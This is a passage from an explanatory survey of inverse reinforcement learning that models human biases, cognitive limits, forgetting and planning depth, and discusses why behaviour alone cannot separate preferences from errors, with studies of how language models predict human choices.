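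It can be hard to tell whether someone misjudges the odds or dislikes risk. Suppose someone takes a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or nothing. A pessimist with $\omega = -0.085$ would do this, because they see the chance of winning as 30% and so value the gamble at only 3. So would someone who knows the odds but dislikes risk. An assistant should tell the pessimist the real odds, but it has no obvious reason to correct the person who dislikes risk. *Risk-sensitive IRL*, which Majumdar, Singh and colleagues developed in 2017, includes an attitude to risk in the human model instead of assuming that people choose by the average outcome.

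In hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. With the formula in the table, a single reward $R$ that is $d$ steps away is worth $R/(1+kRd)$, which has the right shape but doesn't produce the changes of mind for which hyperbolic discounting is best known. Each extra step of delay adds the same amount, $k$, to the reciprocal of the reward's value, so whichever of an earlier and a later reward is worth more from a distance is still worth more up close. A model of temptation needs a formula that lets the ranking flip as the rewards get closer.

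### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans and colleagues use such a formula, dividing each reward by $1+kd$, where $d$ is the delay from the present. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, someone prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is discounted to \$55. If the choice is between \$100 in 30 days and \$110 in 31, they prefer the \$110, because its discounted value is \$3.44, compared with \$3.23 for the \$100. But when day 30 arrives, they switch to the \$100.

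A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this reversal and expects to keep valuing things as they do today, while a *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts their own future choices. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated. Both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop.

Suppose a doughnut gives a reward of 10 when eaten and −8 one step later, while the café meal gives 4 when eaten and another 4 one step later. The shortest route passes the doughnut shop after four steps and reaches the café after six. With $k = 1$, the doughnut is worth $10/5 - 8/6 = 0.67$ at the start and the café meal $4/7 + 4/8 = 1.07$, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth $10 - 8/2 = 6$ and the café meal $4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33$, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short route would end in a doughnut,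 worth 0.67 to her at the start, so she takes a detour that reaches the café in eight steps and is worth 0.84.

The program Evans and colleagues built also infers whether a person is naive or sophisticated. From Alice's path, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

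The program infers beliefs along with preferences. Suppose Beth's detour also passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If she probably thought it was open, the program infers that she probably likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her walk gives no information about whether she likes them.

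People's explanations depended on what they knew about the walker. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area, showed them two earlier trips to the café, and then showed each of them one of the two paths. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Participants without that background ranked temptation lower, and so did the program, because temptation explains these paths only if the values of the two meals fall within a narrow range.

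This agreement shows that the program's explanations seem natural to people, but people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Wrong ideas about how things work

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people who act almost optimally given a mistaken idea of how a device responds. The model represents this mistake as wrong transition probabilities in the person's Bellman equation.

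Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew the players' goal, so they could search for the physics under which the players' moves would have made the most sense. The best fit was a slower version of the game with weaker forces. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed.

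The assistant then used the slower physics to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, and chose the thrusters that would take it there in the real game. It did not need to know where the player wanted to land. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

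The players may not have believed in the slower physics. As Reddy and colleagues point out, people might understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much thought. Slow reactions might also produce a similar fit. The assistance can help in any of these cases, but teaching the players about gravity would help only if their beliefs were the problem.

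The method also depends on having tasks with known goals. With only one such task, the algorithm could explain any key press by modelling the player as expecting it to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites. They also simulated a user who didn't know that their arrow keys were scrambled. Standard IRL couldn't learn this user's rewards, but it could once it had an estimate of the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals. Learning the rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

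### Errors as habits

Some errors repeat without matching any bias in the catalogue. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan consider someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If we know the person's reward function, the Boltzmann model gives route B the same probability on the fifth day as on the first, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

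Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi)),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can be expected to earn. The person in effect draws a policy once and keeps to it, so what they did yesterday helps to predict what they will do today. Suppose the only policies were "always A" and "always B", with A worse by 1 and $\beta = 1$. The model would start with a 27% probability of A and be certain of A after one day. The full version includes policies that mix the routes, so it learns more gradually.

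They tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted a player's next move no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games, even though its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

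An AI partner trained with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human than one trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, letting the AI partner remember the human's earlier moves made little difference, so the improvement may have come more from practising with a wider range of partners than from adapting to the current partner's habits.

Every Overcooked player wants to deliver soup, so a repeated detour in the kitchen is clearly a mistake, but there is no such agreed goal for judging Sam's doughnut habit. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about rewards, but they left this for later work.

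### When a bias helps the assistant

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a rational one, as long as the assistant models the bias correctly. They simulated people because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases or check an inferred reward against the true one.

The experiment used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. The person earned a reward only when leaving one of three states, and each of the three rewards could take four values, giving $4^3 = 64$ candidate reward functions. The assistant watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule, with the correct human model, to infer which of the 64 the person had. At its most helpful strength, every type of bias except loss aversion led to better inferences than full rationality did, and optimism gave the best results. Many other strengths made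 inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

Rational people with different preferences may act the same way. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a right-hand lane with two slower cars in it, and gave the driver one of four weights on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same at lower weights, but at high enough weights they went off the road to overtake the car in front.

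Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead therefore taught the assistant almost nothing. On average it gave the correct weight a probability of about 25%, which is what it would get by guessing among the four. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, it reached about 50%. (These are geometric averages, which I calculated from the reported scores.)

Noise can be informative in the same way. If a doughnut is worth $\theta$ more than a salad, a rational Sam always buys the doughnut, whether $\theta$ is 1 or 100. A Boltzmann-rational Sam buys it more often the larger $\theta$ is, so an assistant that already knew $\beta$ could work out $\theta$ from enough purchases.

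Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they haven't tested this with real people.

### When a bias passes for noise

However, when the assistant treated biased people as merely noisy, using the Boltzmann model with a $\beta$ of 10, its conclusions could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better not to watch them at all.

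One example is a grid with a small reward close by and a larger one further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead goes for the small reward because the larger one is more than four steps away. An assistant that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other. The person's path would be a series of very unlikely mistakes under the true reward function, so the assistant all but rules that function out.

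Some of this damage probably comes from setting $\beta$ as high as 10. But a better $\beta$ can't replace a model of the bias, as Ghosal and colleagues' results for optimism and pessimism showed.

A rough model of the bias may be good enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an assistant that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it attributed short-sightedness to a low discount factor but the person was planning a fixed number of steps ahead. However, the assistant needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Each simulated person also had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once.

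### What language models assume about people

An assistant built on a large language model already has an implicit model of human behaviour, acquired in training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, examined this in five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They asked the models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a sure \$5 or an even chance of \$10 or nothing.

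When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices, which had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

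The models were much better at matching people's interpretations of each other. Liu and colleagues gave them 47 choices between sets of sweets and asked which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in a 2017 experiment. Those people had interpreted the choices almost exactly as if the chooser were rational. A language model's account of someone's motives can therefore sound right and still be wrong. This is also a reason to be careful about using human judges as a standard, although the judges in Evans and colleagues' study did consider temptation when the map suggested it.

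Later studies have used other tasks, such as the guess-the-number game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone is rational and expects the same of the others, they all pick 0, but hardly anyone does. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) found that most of the 2024 models it tested picked lower numbers than people do and treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. The published version also covered newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they expected too much logic from the other players.

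Language models can predict some biases well. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. Participants tended to stick with whatever option the chatbot presented as the status quo, and the wording of the options affected their choices. Some of these effects grew when the earlier conversation had been mentally demanding. Given a person's demographic details and the conversation so far, language models reproduced these patterns, though their accuracy varied across decisions. The GPT-4 family did better than the newer GPT-5.

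*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested *digital twins*, which are language models that stand in for particular people. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 bias effects found in the real people, with DeepSeek V4-Flash reproducing the most. One task tested probability matching, in which people spread their guesses in proportion to the odds instead of always guessing the more likely outcome. Every language model chose the option that maximised its chances, but only 30% of the people did.

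Simulated people can be more rational than real people in some situations and less rational in others. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared language models with participants in business experiments and found that the models' decisions were closer to the best ones on average. But when people forecast demand, they overreact to recent changes in a stable market and underreact in an unstable one. The models reacted less than people in both, so they were more rational than people in the stable market but less rational in the unstable one.

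Other studies examine language models' own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that those built for reasoning tend to choose gambles rationally, regardless of how the options are worded. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people, and training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain much of the difference. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models are becoming more risk-neutral over time, perhaps because they apply the expected-value rule better.

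When GPT-4o chose in a participant's place in Liu and colleagues' experiments, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the expected-value rule. Its predictions of participants' choices were about as rational, although a language model could choose rationally itself and still predict that people won't.

Training on people's actual choices may change this. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to predict choices from the same collection of gambles that Liu and colleagues used. The reasoning it produced after training referred to framing, anchoring and the overweighting of large gains.

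## Limited thinking, memory and attention

A human model can describe a particular bias, but it can also start from what people lack, such as time, memory, information or computing power. Researchers call deciding within such limits *bounded rationality*. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that models of choice should fit what people can actually know and work out.

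Simon suggested that people often *satisfice*, meaning that they take the first option they find that is good enough. Suppose the canteen has three counters in a row, and Sam values a doughnut at 3, soup at 4 and salad at 5. If Sam takes the first lunch worth at least 3 and the doughnuts are by the door, Sam eats doughnuts every day. If the canteen swaps the doughnuts and the salad, Sam eats salad every day. An assistant that had seen only the first layout and assumed noisy choice would conclude that Sam likes doughnuts best, when Sam likes them least.

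*Resource rationality* makes the stronger claim that people maximise expected value after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes and the limits of their minds. Ho and Griffiths explain that it appeals to engineers because they need a theory that is accurate and also works in new situations. Perfect rationality gives a prediction for any situation, but the prediction is often wrong. A list of biases is accurate where psychologists have tested it, but in a new situation it is hard to know which bias will dominate. Resource rationality is an attempt to meet both needs. The closely related view called *computational rationality* also treats behaviour as the best available use of limited mental resources.

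Satisficing can be resource-rational. Suppose Sam can take a doughnut worth 3 or look at the next counter, which Sam thinks is equally likely to have something worth 1 or 5. Looking would improve lunch by 2 half the time, so the average gain is 1. If the time and effort of looking outweigh that gain, Sam should take the doughnut, as a satisficer with a threshold of 3 would. But resource rationality also provides a way to set the threshold, and predicts that Sam will look further on days when looking is easier.

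### Noise as saved effort

The Boltzmann formula can come out of this kind of trade-off. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, list a type of planner that maximises value minus a cost for departing from a default policy. For a single choice, the person picks the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

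Here $\pi_0$ is the default, what the person would do without thinking. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the person follows the default, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it.

At the best $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't help, so the marginal gain must equal the same constant $c$ for every action:

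$$Q(a) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \alpha = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\alpha}}.$$

If the default $\pi_0$ gives every action the same probability, it cancels and this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. A low $\beta$ then means that thinking takes a lot of effort, whereas in the usual IRL reading it means that the person often makes mistakes.

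Suppose again that Sam chooses a doughnut over a salad eight times in ten, with $\beta = 1$, an even default, and a doughnut worth 1.39 more than a salad. Deciding takes effort worth 0.19 a day. Making sure of a doughnut every day would raise that to 0.69, while the extra doughnuts would add only 0.28, so Sam is right not to make the extra effort. An assistant that ordered a doughnut every day would save Sam the effort of deciding and provide the extra doughnuts, for a total gain of 0.47 a day. With the same data, the gain would be 0.28 if the noise were error, and there would be a loss of 0.22 if the noise came from passing moods, as in the random-utility version.

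The default can also influence choices more than the preference does. Suppose Sam would buy a doughnut nine times in ten out of habit, and thinking reduces this to eight in ten. Then $\beta\Delta = \ln 4 - \ln 9 = -0.81$, so Sam prefers salad. If the default were even, the same purchases would mean that Sam prefers doughnuts, and the purchases alone don't show which default Sam has.

Jarrett and colleagues call the general method *inverse decision modelling*. The researcher fixes some parts of the planner, such as the goal, and learns the others from behaviour. Standard IRL is the special case in which the reward is learned and the person's way of planning is fixed. Their main example adds penalties for departing from default beliefs, so researchers can use it to describe someone as inflexible, optimistic or slow to accept surprises. They aim to understand how people such as doctors currently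 decide, which they see as necessary before improving those decisions.

### Inferring where planning stops

A penalty for departing from a default does not explain why some decisions are harder than others. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its true value, regardless of how hard that value is to work out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to estimate the value of every action perfectly, so the model does not describe someone whose thinking is limited.

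*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a maze. Someone goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When finding the way to the orange star takes more searching, they go to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is not any longer than before. No reward function makes both choices optimal, but they make sense if the person prefers the orange star and can look only a few moves ahead. An assistant with this information could tell the person which way to turn first.

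Their model gives each person a *budget*, the number of steps for which they run a planning procedure before acting. The budget can change from one decision to the next, so the model adds up over the possibilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b \mid \text{person})\; \pi(a \mid s;\, r, b).$$

The last term is the probability of the action if the person has reward function $r$ and stops planning after $b$ steps. Fitting the model means finding the rewards and budgets that make the observed actions most likely. This would be slow if every budget needed its own calculation, so Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A run of 20 steps also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps.

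Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on routes that five simulated agents took through a maze with five exits. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and planned with the same procedure that the model assumes. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, whose estimates of $\beta$ barely differed between the agents. They attributed the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, which are what an assistant most needs to get right.

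The other two tests used human data. One was a language game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. If two of the three could pass for purple, a thoughtful speaker may call the target "blue". The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. From data on 948 games, the model inferred that speakers reasoned about the listener only when the colours were hard to tell apart, and that the least successful pairs never did. But it predicted the target no better than simpler models. With players grouped by skill, it scored 84.0%, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With games grouped by difficulty, it scored 82.7%, against 83.5%.

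In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% for a version with one fixed budget and 42.1% for an imitation model that did no search. These gains are small, but the budgets look sensible because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time the players had. Chess players all want to win, so this test shows that the model can measure a limit when the goal is known, but not that it can infer a goal and a limit together.

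### Acting well on bad memories

People also forget. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone looking for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. The search looks irrational to anyone who saw where the phone was left, but it may be a sensible response to a faulty memory.

In this model, the person has a *corrupted history*, a private version of everything they have seen and done. A memory can change long after the event, at a rate set by a personal limit $\theta$. The person works out what is probably true by applying Bayes' rule to the corrupted history. They must redo this at every step, because losing an old memory can change what they should infer from all the others. They then choose the action that seems best given those beliefs, with a little Boltzmann noise.

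Zhu and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze. The walker starts in a corridor, looks into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball, and then must go to the arm at the top that contains the same object. The walker earns more by arriving sooner. At every step, the walker forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability $\theta$.

With a perfect memory ($\theta = 0$), the simulated walker looked once and went straight to the right arm. With $\theta = 0.4$, it stayed to look several times. Repeated looks help because a single sighting has only a 36% chance of surviving two rounds of forgetting, but if the walker also looked on the two previous steps, the chance that at least one sighting survives is 56%. With $\theta = 0.7$, it forgot on the way and went back to check. With no memory at all ($\theta = 1$), it didn't look and picked an arm at random. Zhu and colleagues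 trained a separate policy for each level of forgetting, so the walkers plan around their poor memory, as a sophisticated planner plans around temptation, and would behave differently from a person who overrates their memory.

An observer who wants to infer $\theta$ also has to consider what the walker currently remembers. The number of possible corrupted histories soon becomes unmanageable, so Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*. A particle is a weighted guess. The outer particles are guesses about $\theta$, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about the walker's current memories. After every move, the filter does the following:

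1. It updates each guessed memory with what the walker has just seen, and lets it decay at the rate for its $\theta$.
2. It works out what a walker with those memories would believe.
3. It looks up how likely a walker with those beliefs and that $\theta$ would be to make the observed move.
4. It multiplies the weight of the guessed memory by this probability.
5. It multiplies the weight of each $\theta$ by the average probability across its guessed memories, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

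Suppose the filter gives equal weight to $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.7$, and the walker turns back towards the room. Suppose also that walkers turn back 2% of the time if they remember the object and 80% of the time if they have forgotten it. If $\theta = 0$, every guessed memory still contains the object, so the probability of the move is 0.02. If $\theta = 0.7$ and half the guessed memories have lost the object, the probability is the average of 0.02 and 0.80, which is 0.41. This one move raises the weight on $\theta = 0.7$, the forgetful walker, from 50% to 95%. Within that guess, the memories that have lost the object now have 98% of the weight.

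In the simulations, the average error in $\theta$ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps it was below 0.01. Some values were harder to tell apart. When the true value was 0.4, for example, the filter also gave 0.6 substantial probability for a while, because walkers with these two values often act alike.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the walker of something it had seen, or tell it which way to go. The assistant was penalised slightly for a reminder and more for direct advice. It mostly left walkers alone if $\theta$ was 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and advice when $\theta$ was between 0.4 and 0.8, usually just before the walker had to choose an arm. It relied more on direct advice when $\theta$ was 0.9 or more, since the walker would forget a reminder straight away. For Sam, a reminder would be "the salad bar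 is open today", which leaves the choice to Sam, and direct advice would be "get the salad".

All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the observer already knew the maze, what the walker wanted, and how the walker's memory worked apart from the value of $\theta$. The true $\theta$ was always one of the eleven values the filter considered. The simulated walkers also believed every reminder, and followed advice whenever they were unsure enough. People may ignore reminders or resent them, and an assistant that didn't know the goal might mistake a second look at the room for interest in it.

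### Foresight that changes with the situation

People may also plan further ahead at some moments than at others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer these differences from two computer tasks. In one, 52 people crossed busy roads within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway.

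Their method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains two systems against each other. One learns a reward that scores the participant's moves above those of a simulated player, and the other trains the simulated player to earn more of that reward. Kim and colleagues trained four simulated players for each participant. All four shared one reward but added it up over different numbers of steps: 2, 3, 5 or 10 for crossing, and 12, 16, 20 or 24 for driving (2.4 to 4.8 seconds). They then fitted a *router*, which sets how much weight each player's choice gets. This is like Jacob and colleagues' sum over budgets, except that the weights depend on what is happening on the road.

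They tested the method on episodes it hadn't seen, and measured how often the action it rated most likely was the one the participant took:

| Method | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mix of depths that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
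| Plain imitation, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

On the crossing task, most of the improvement came from putting any limit on foresight. Letting the limit vary with the situation added another 3 percentage points there and 4 on the highway. Plain imitation still predicted people better, and a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also did better on the highway. Accuracy alone is therefore no reason to think that people plan this way.

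The "depth" is also only a stand-in for foresight, because each simulated player has a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond its last step. If those estimates were perfect, the depth would make no difference on average. The inferred rewards differed only moderately from those of standard adversarial IRL, with a correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Repeat runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.88. Kim and colleagues don't treat the rewards as the participants' true preferences.

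Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaire answers. On the crossing task, people whose depth varied more from one situation to another reported less anxiety, with a correlation of −0.295 (95% interval −0.53 to −0.02, p = 0.033). The correlation shrank to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after they controlled for task performance.

The other comparison was between motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, and how much a person's planning depth changed near a vehicle. The correlation was −0.175 for crossing (p = 0.214) and 0.290 for driving (p = 0.048). Controlling for task score made these −0.245 (p = 0.080) and 0.423 (p = 0.003). The signs differ because people generally planned less far ahead near a vehicle when crossing and further ahead when driving. In both tasks, more impulsive people seemed to change their planning depth more in the usual direction for that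 task.

The anxiety result depends heavily on how long the router was trained. Kim and colleagues chose the training length partly because it made the depth measures more repeatable. A router that stopped training early predicted unseen behaviour slightly better, but its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. With 20 times as much training as in the main analysis, the correlation was −0.34 and the predictions were clearly worse.

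Kim and colleagues also simulated people whose mix of planning depths never changed with the situation. The method still estimated about half the usual variability, and this variability had a correlation of −0.24 with anxiety. So the link with anxiety may reflect how far ahead people generally plan rather than how much they adjust. The change near a vehicle held up better in this kind of check, but on the highway it was poorly reproducible, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between training runs. Kim and colleagues warn against using the depths for screening or diagnosis. Even a weak link between how people cross a simulated road and their anxiety raises questions about privacy.

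### People who are still learning

Someone can also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like, like the film viewer who hadn't discovered thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that watching such a person can reveal their best option without revealing how much they value the other options.

The proof uses a learner who always picks the same option. If Sam buys only doughnuts, an assistant can't tell from Sam's purchases whether Sam loves doughnuts or likes everything equally. But the assistant can still do nearly as well as the learner just by repeating the learner's previous choice.

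They also prove a more hopeful result for learners who stay noisy. Suppose Sam's estimates of each lunch approach the truth, and Sam chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$. The observer can then work backwards from $p(a)$, the share of the time Sam has chosen each option:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \text{average of } \log p \text{ over all options}\Big).$$

If Sam tries doughnuts and salads equally often for ten afternoons and then buys doughnuts 80% of the time, the record after 100 afternoons should show about 77 doughnuts. With $\beta = 1$, the observer would estimate from this record that Sam values the doughnut 1.21 more than the salad. After 1,000 afternoons the estimate is 1.37, close to the true 1.39, because the early experiments matter less as the record grows. The guarantee is weaker for options that the person rarely picks, since the observer has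 little evidence about them.

### Do limits explain irrationality away?

Zhu and colleagues argue that behaviour which looks irrational is often a rational response to cognitive limits and mistaken beliefs. This is surely true of some behaviour, but if researchers can choose the limit freely, they can explain any behaviour as rational.

The formula for the cost of thinking shows how. Take any behaviour $\pi$ and any values $Q$, and suppose the person's default is

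$$\pi_0(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\beta Q(a)}.$$

Multiplying this default by $e^{\beta Q(a)}$ gives back $\pi$, so the behaviour is the best trade-off between value and effort. With $\beta = 1$, choosing doughnuts eight times in ten, as Sam does, is optimal both for someone who values salad 2 more than doughnuts and has a default of 97% doughnuts, and for someone who values doughnuts 2 more than salad and has a default of 35% doughnuts. The default can now account for any difference between Sam's choices and values, as temptation did before, so the assistant is no closer to knowing what Sam wants.

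Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a different objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Computational and resource rationality might explain many biases as the best use of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they call certainly false. A strong craving for sugar may have helped Sam's ancestors survive when food was scarce. That would explain why Sam finds doughnuts hard to resist, but it wouldn't show that Sam wants to eat them.

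This objection applies to explanations that appeal to our evolutionary past. It is weaker against models like Zhu and colleagues', in which the person pursues their own goal with the memory they have. The first problem still applies to those models, because a limit nobody has measured could be used to explain any behaviour.

The best reply is to measure the limit separately. In chess, the clock limits thinking time regardless of the model, and the budgets in Jacob and colleagues' model rose when players had more time. Players' ratings offer a similar check. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the depths in their model by putting the same person under time pressure. A researcher could also measure someone's memory in one task and use the result, without adjusting it, to predict their behaviour in another. Once the limit is fixed in this way, the model's predictions can be proved wrong. For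 example, if Sam buys doughnuts only because Sam forgets that the salad bar is open, a well-timed reminder should change what Sam buys.

So far, the support for this reply comes mostly from tasks with an agreed goal, such as winning at chess. Measuring Sam's memory would rule out some explanations of the doughnuts. But the inference to Sam's preferences also assumes that Sam makes the best use of that memory, and measuring it wouldn't show whether that is true.

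Even when a model correctly accounts for a person's limits, the outcome may not be what the person wanted. The walker with no memory does the best it can by guessing, but still ends up in the wrong arm of the maze half the time. It would do better with an assistant that told it which way to turn.

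## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Temptation, forgetfulness or habit can explain Sam's doughnuts just as well as a liking for them can. More data would remove only some of this ambiguity. Some reward functions differ only in their units, which doesn't matter in practice. Others predict the same choices in Sam's present canteen but different choices in another, so an assistant could tell them apart by watching Sam somewhere new. The hardest ambiguity to remove arises because a different reward combined with a different planner can produce the same behaviour in every possible canteen.

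### Differences in units

A quantity is *unidentifiable* if no amount of the available kind of data could determine it. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change how a perfect chooser acts in any environment. As with noisy choosers, the units matter only when an assistant must weigh one person's rewards against another's.

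We also can't rule out, from watching someone, that they value everything equally. A person who doesn't care what happens could do anything, including what Sam does. Amin and Singh deal with this by requiring an algorithm to be right only about people who do care about something.

### Rewards that fit only one canteen

Suppose again that Sam's discount factor is 0.5 and that a doughnut is worth 5 now and −4 an hour later, when Sam feels sluggish. Its total discounted value is 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. A doughnut worth 3 now and nothing later has the same total, so Sam would buy it just as often. The purchases don't show whether Sam minds the sluggish hour.

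This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It changes a reward function without changing the best policy:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The *potential* $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. Entering a state $s'$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and leaving it one step later subtracts $\Phi(s')$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two cancel. Only $-\Phi(s)$ remains, where $s$ is the state the person started in, and it doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every action. In Sam's case, $\Phi$ is −4 for the sluggish hour and 0 elsewhere.

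Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains when the assistant knows the planner exactly. They assume a version of the Boltzmann model in which people allow for their own later noise. For any policy $\pi$, and any values $v$ we care to give the states, exactly one reward function fits:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

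With 10 states and two actions, there are 20 rewards to find. The policy gives only 10 independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values $v$, which behaviour in that one environment does not constrain at all.

Watching Sam in a second environment can settle them. Suppose the canteen changes its recipe so that doughnuts no longer make Sam sluggish. If Sam minded the sluggish hour, the doughnut's lead over the salad grows from 1 to 3, and with a $\beta$ of 1.39 the share of the time Sam buys doughnuts rises from 80% to 98%. If Sam never minded it, the share stays at 80%.

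Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh prove a similar result for people who choose perfectly, and show that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few. Both results require the assistant to know the planner.

Without such experiments, a reward that fits perfectly can fail badly when conditions change slightly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a reward learned under one discount factor may recommend the wrong policy under another, however close the two are. For instance, a doughnut worth 505 now and −1,004 an hour later also has a total value of 3 when the discount factor is 0.5, but about −7 when it is 0.51. The same problem arises if the effects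 of actions change slightly.

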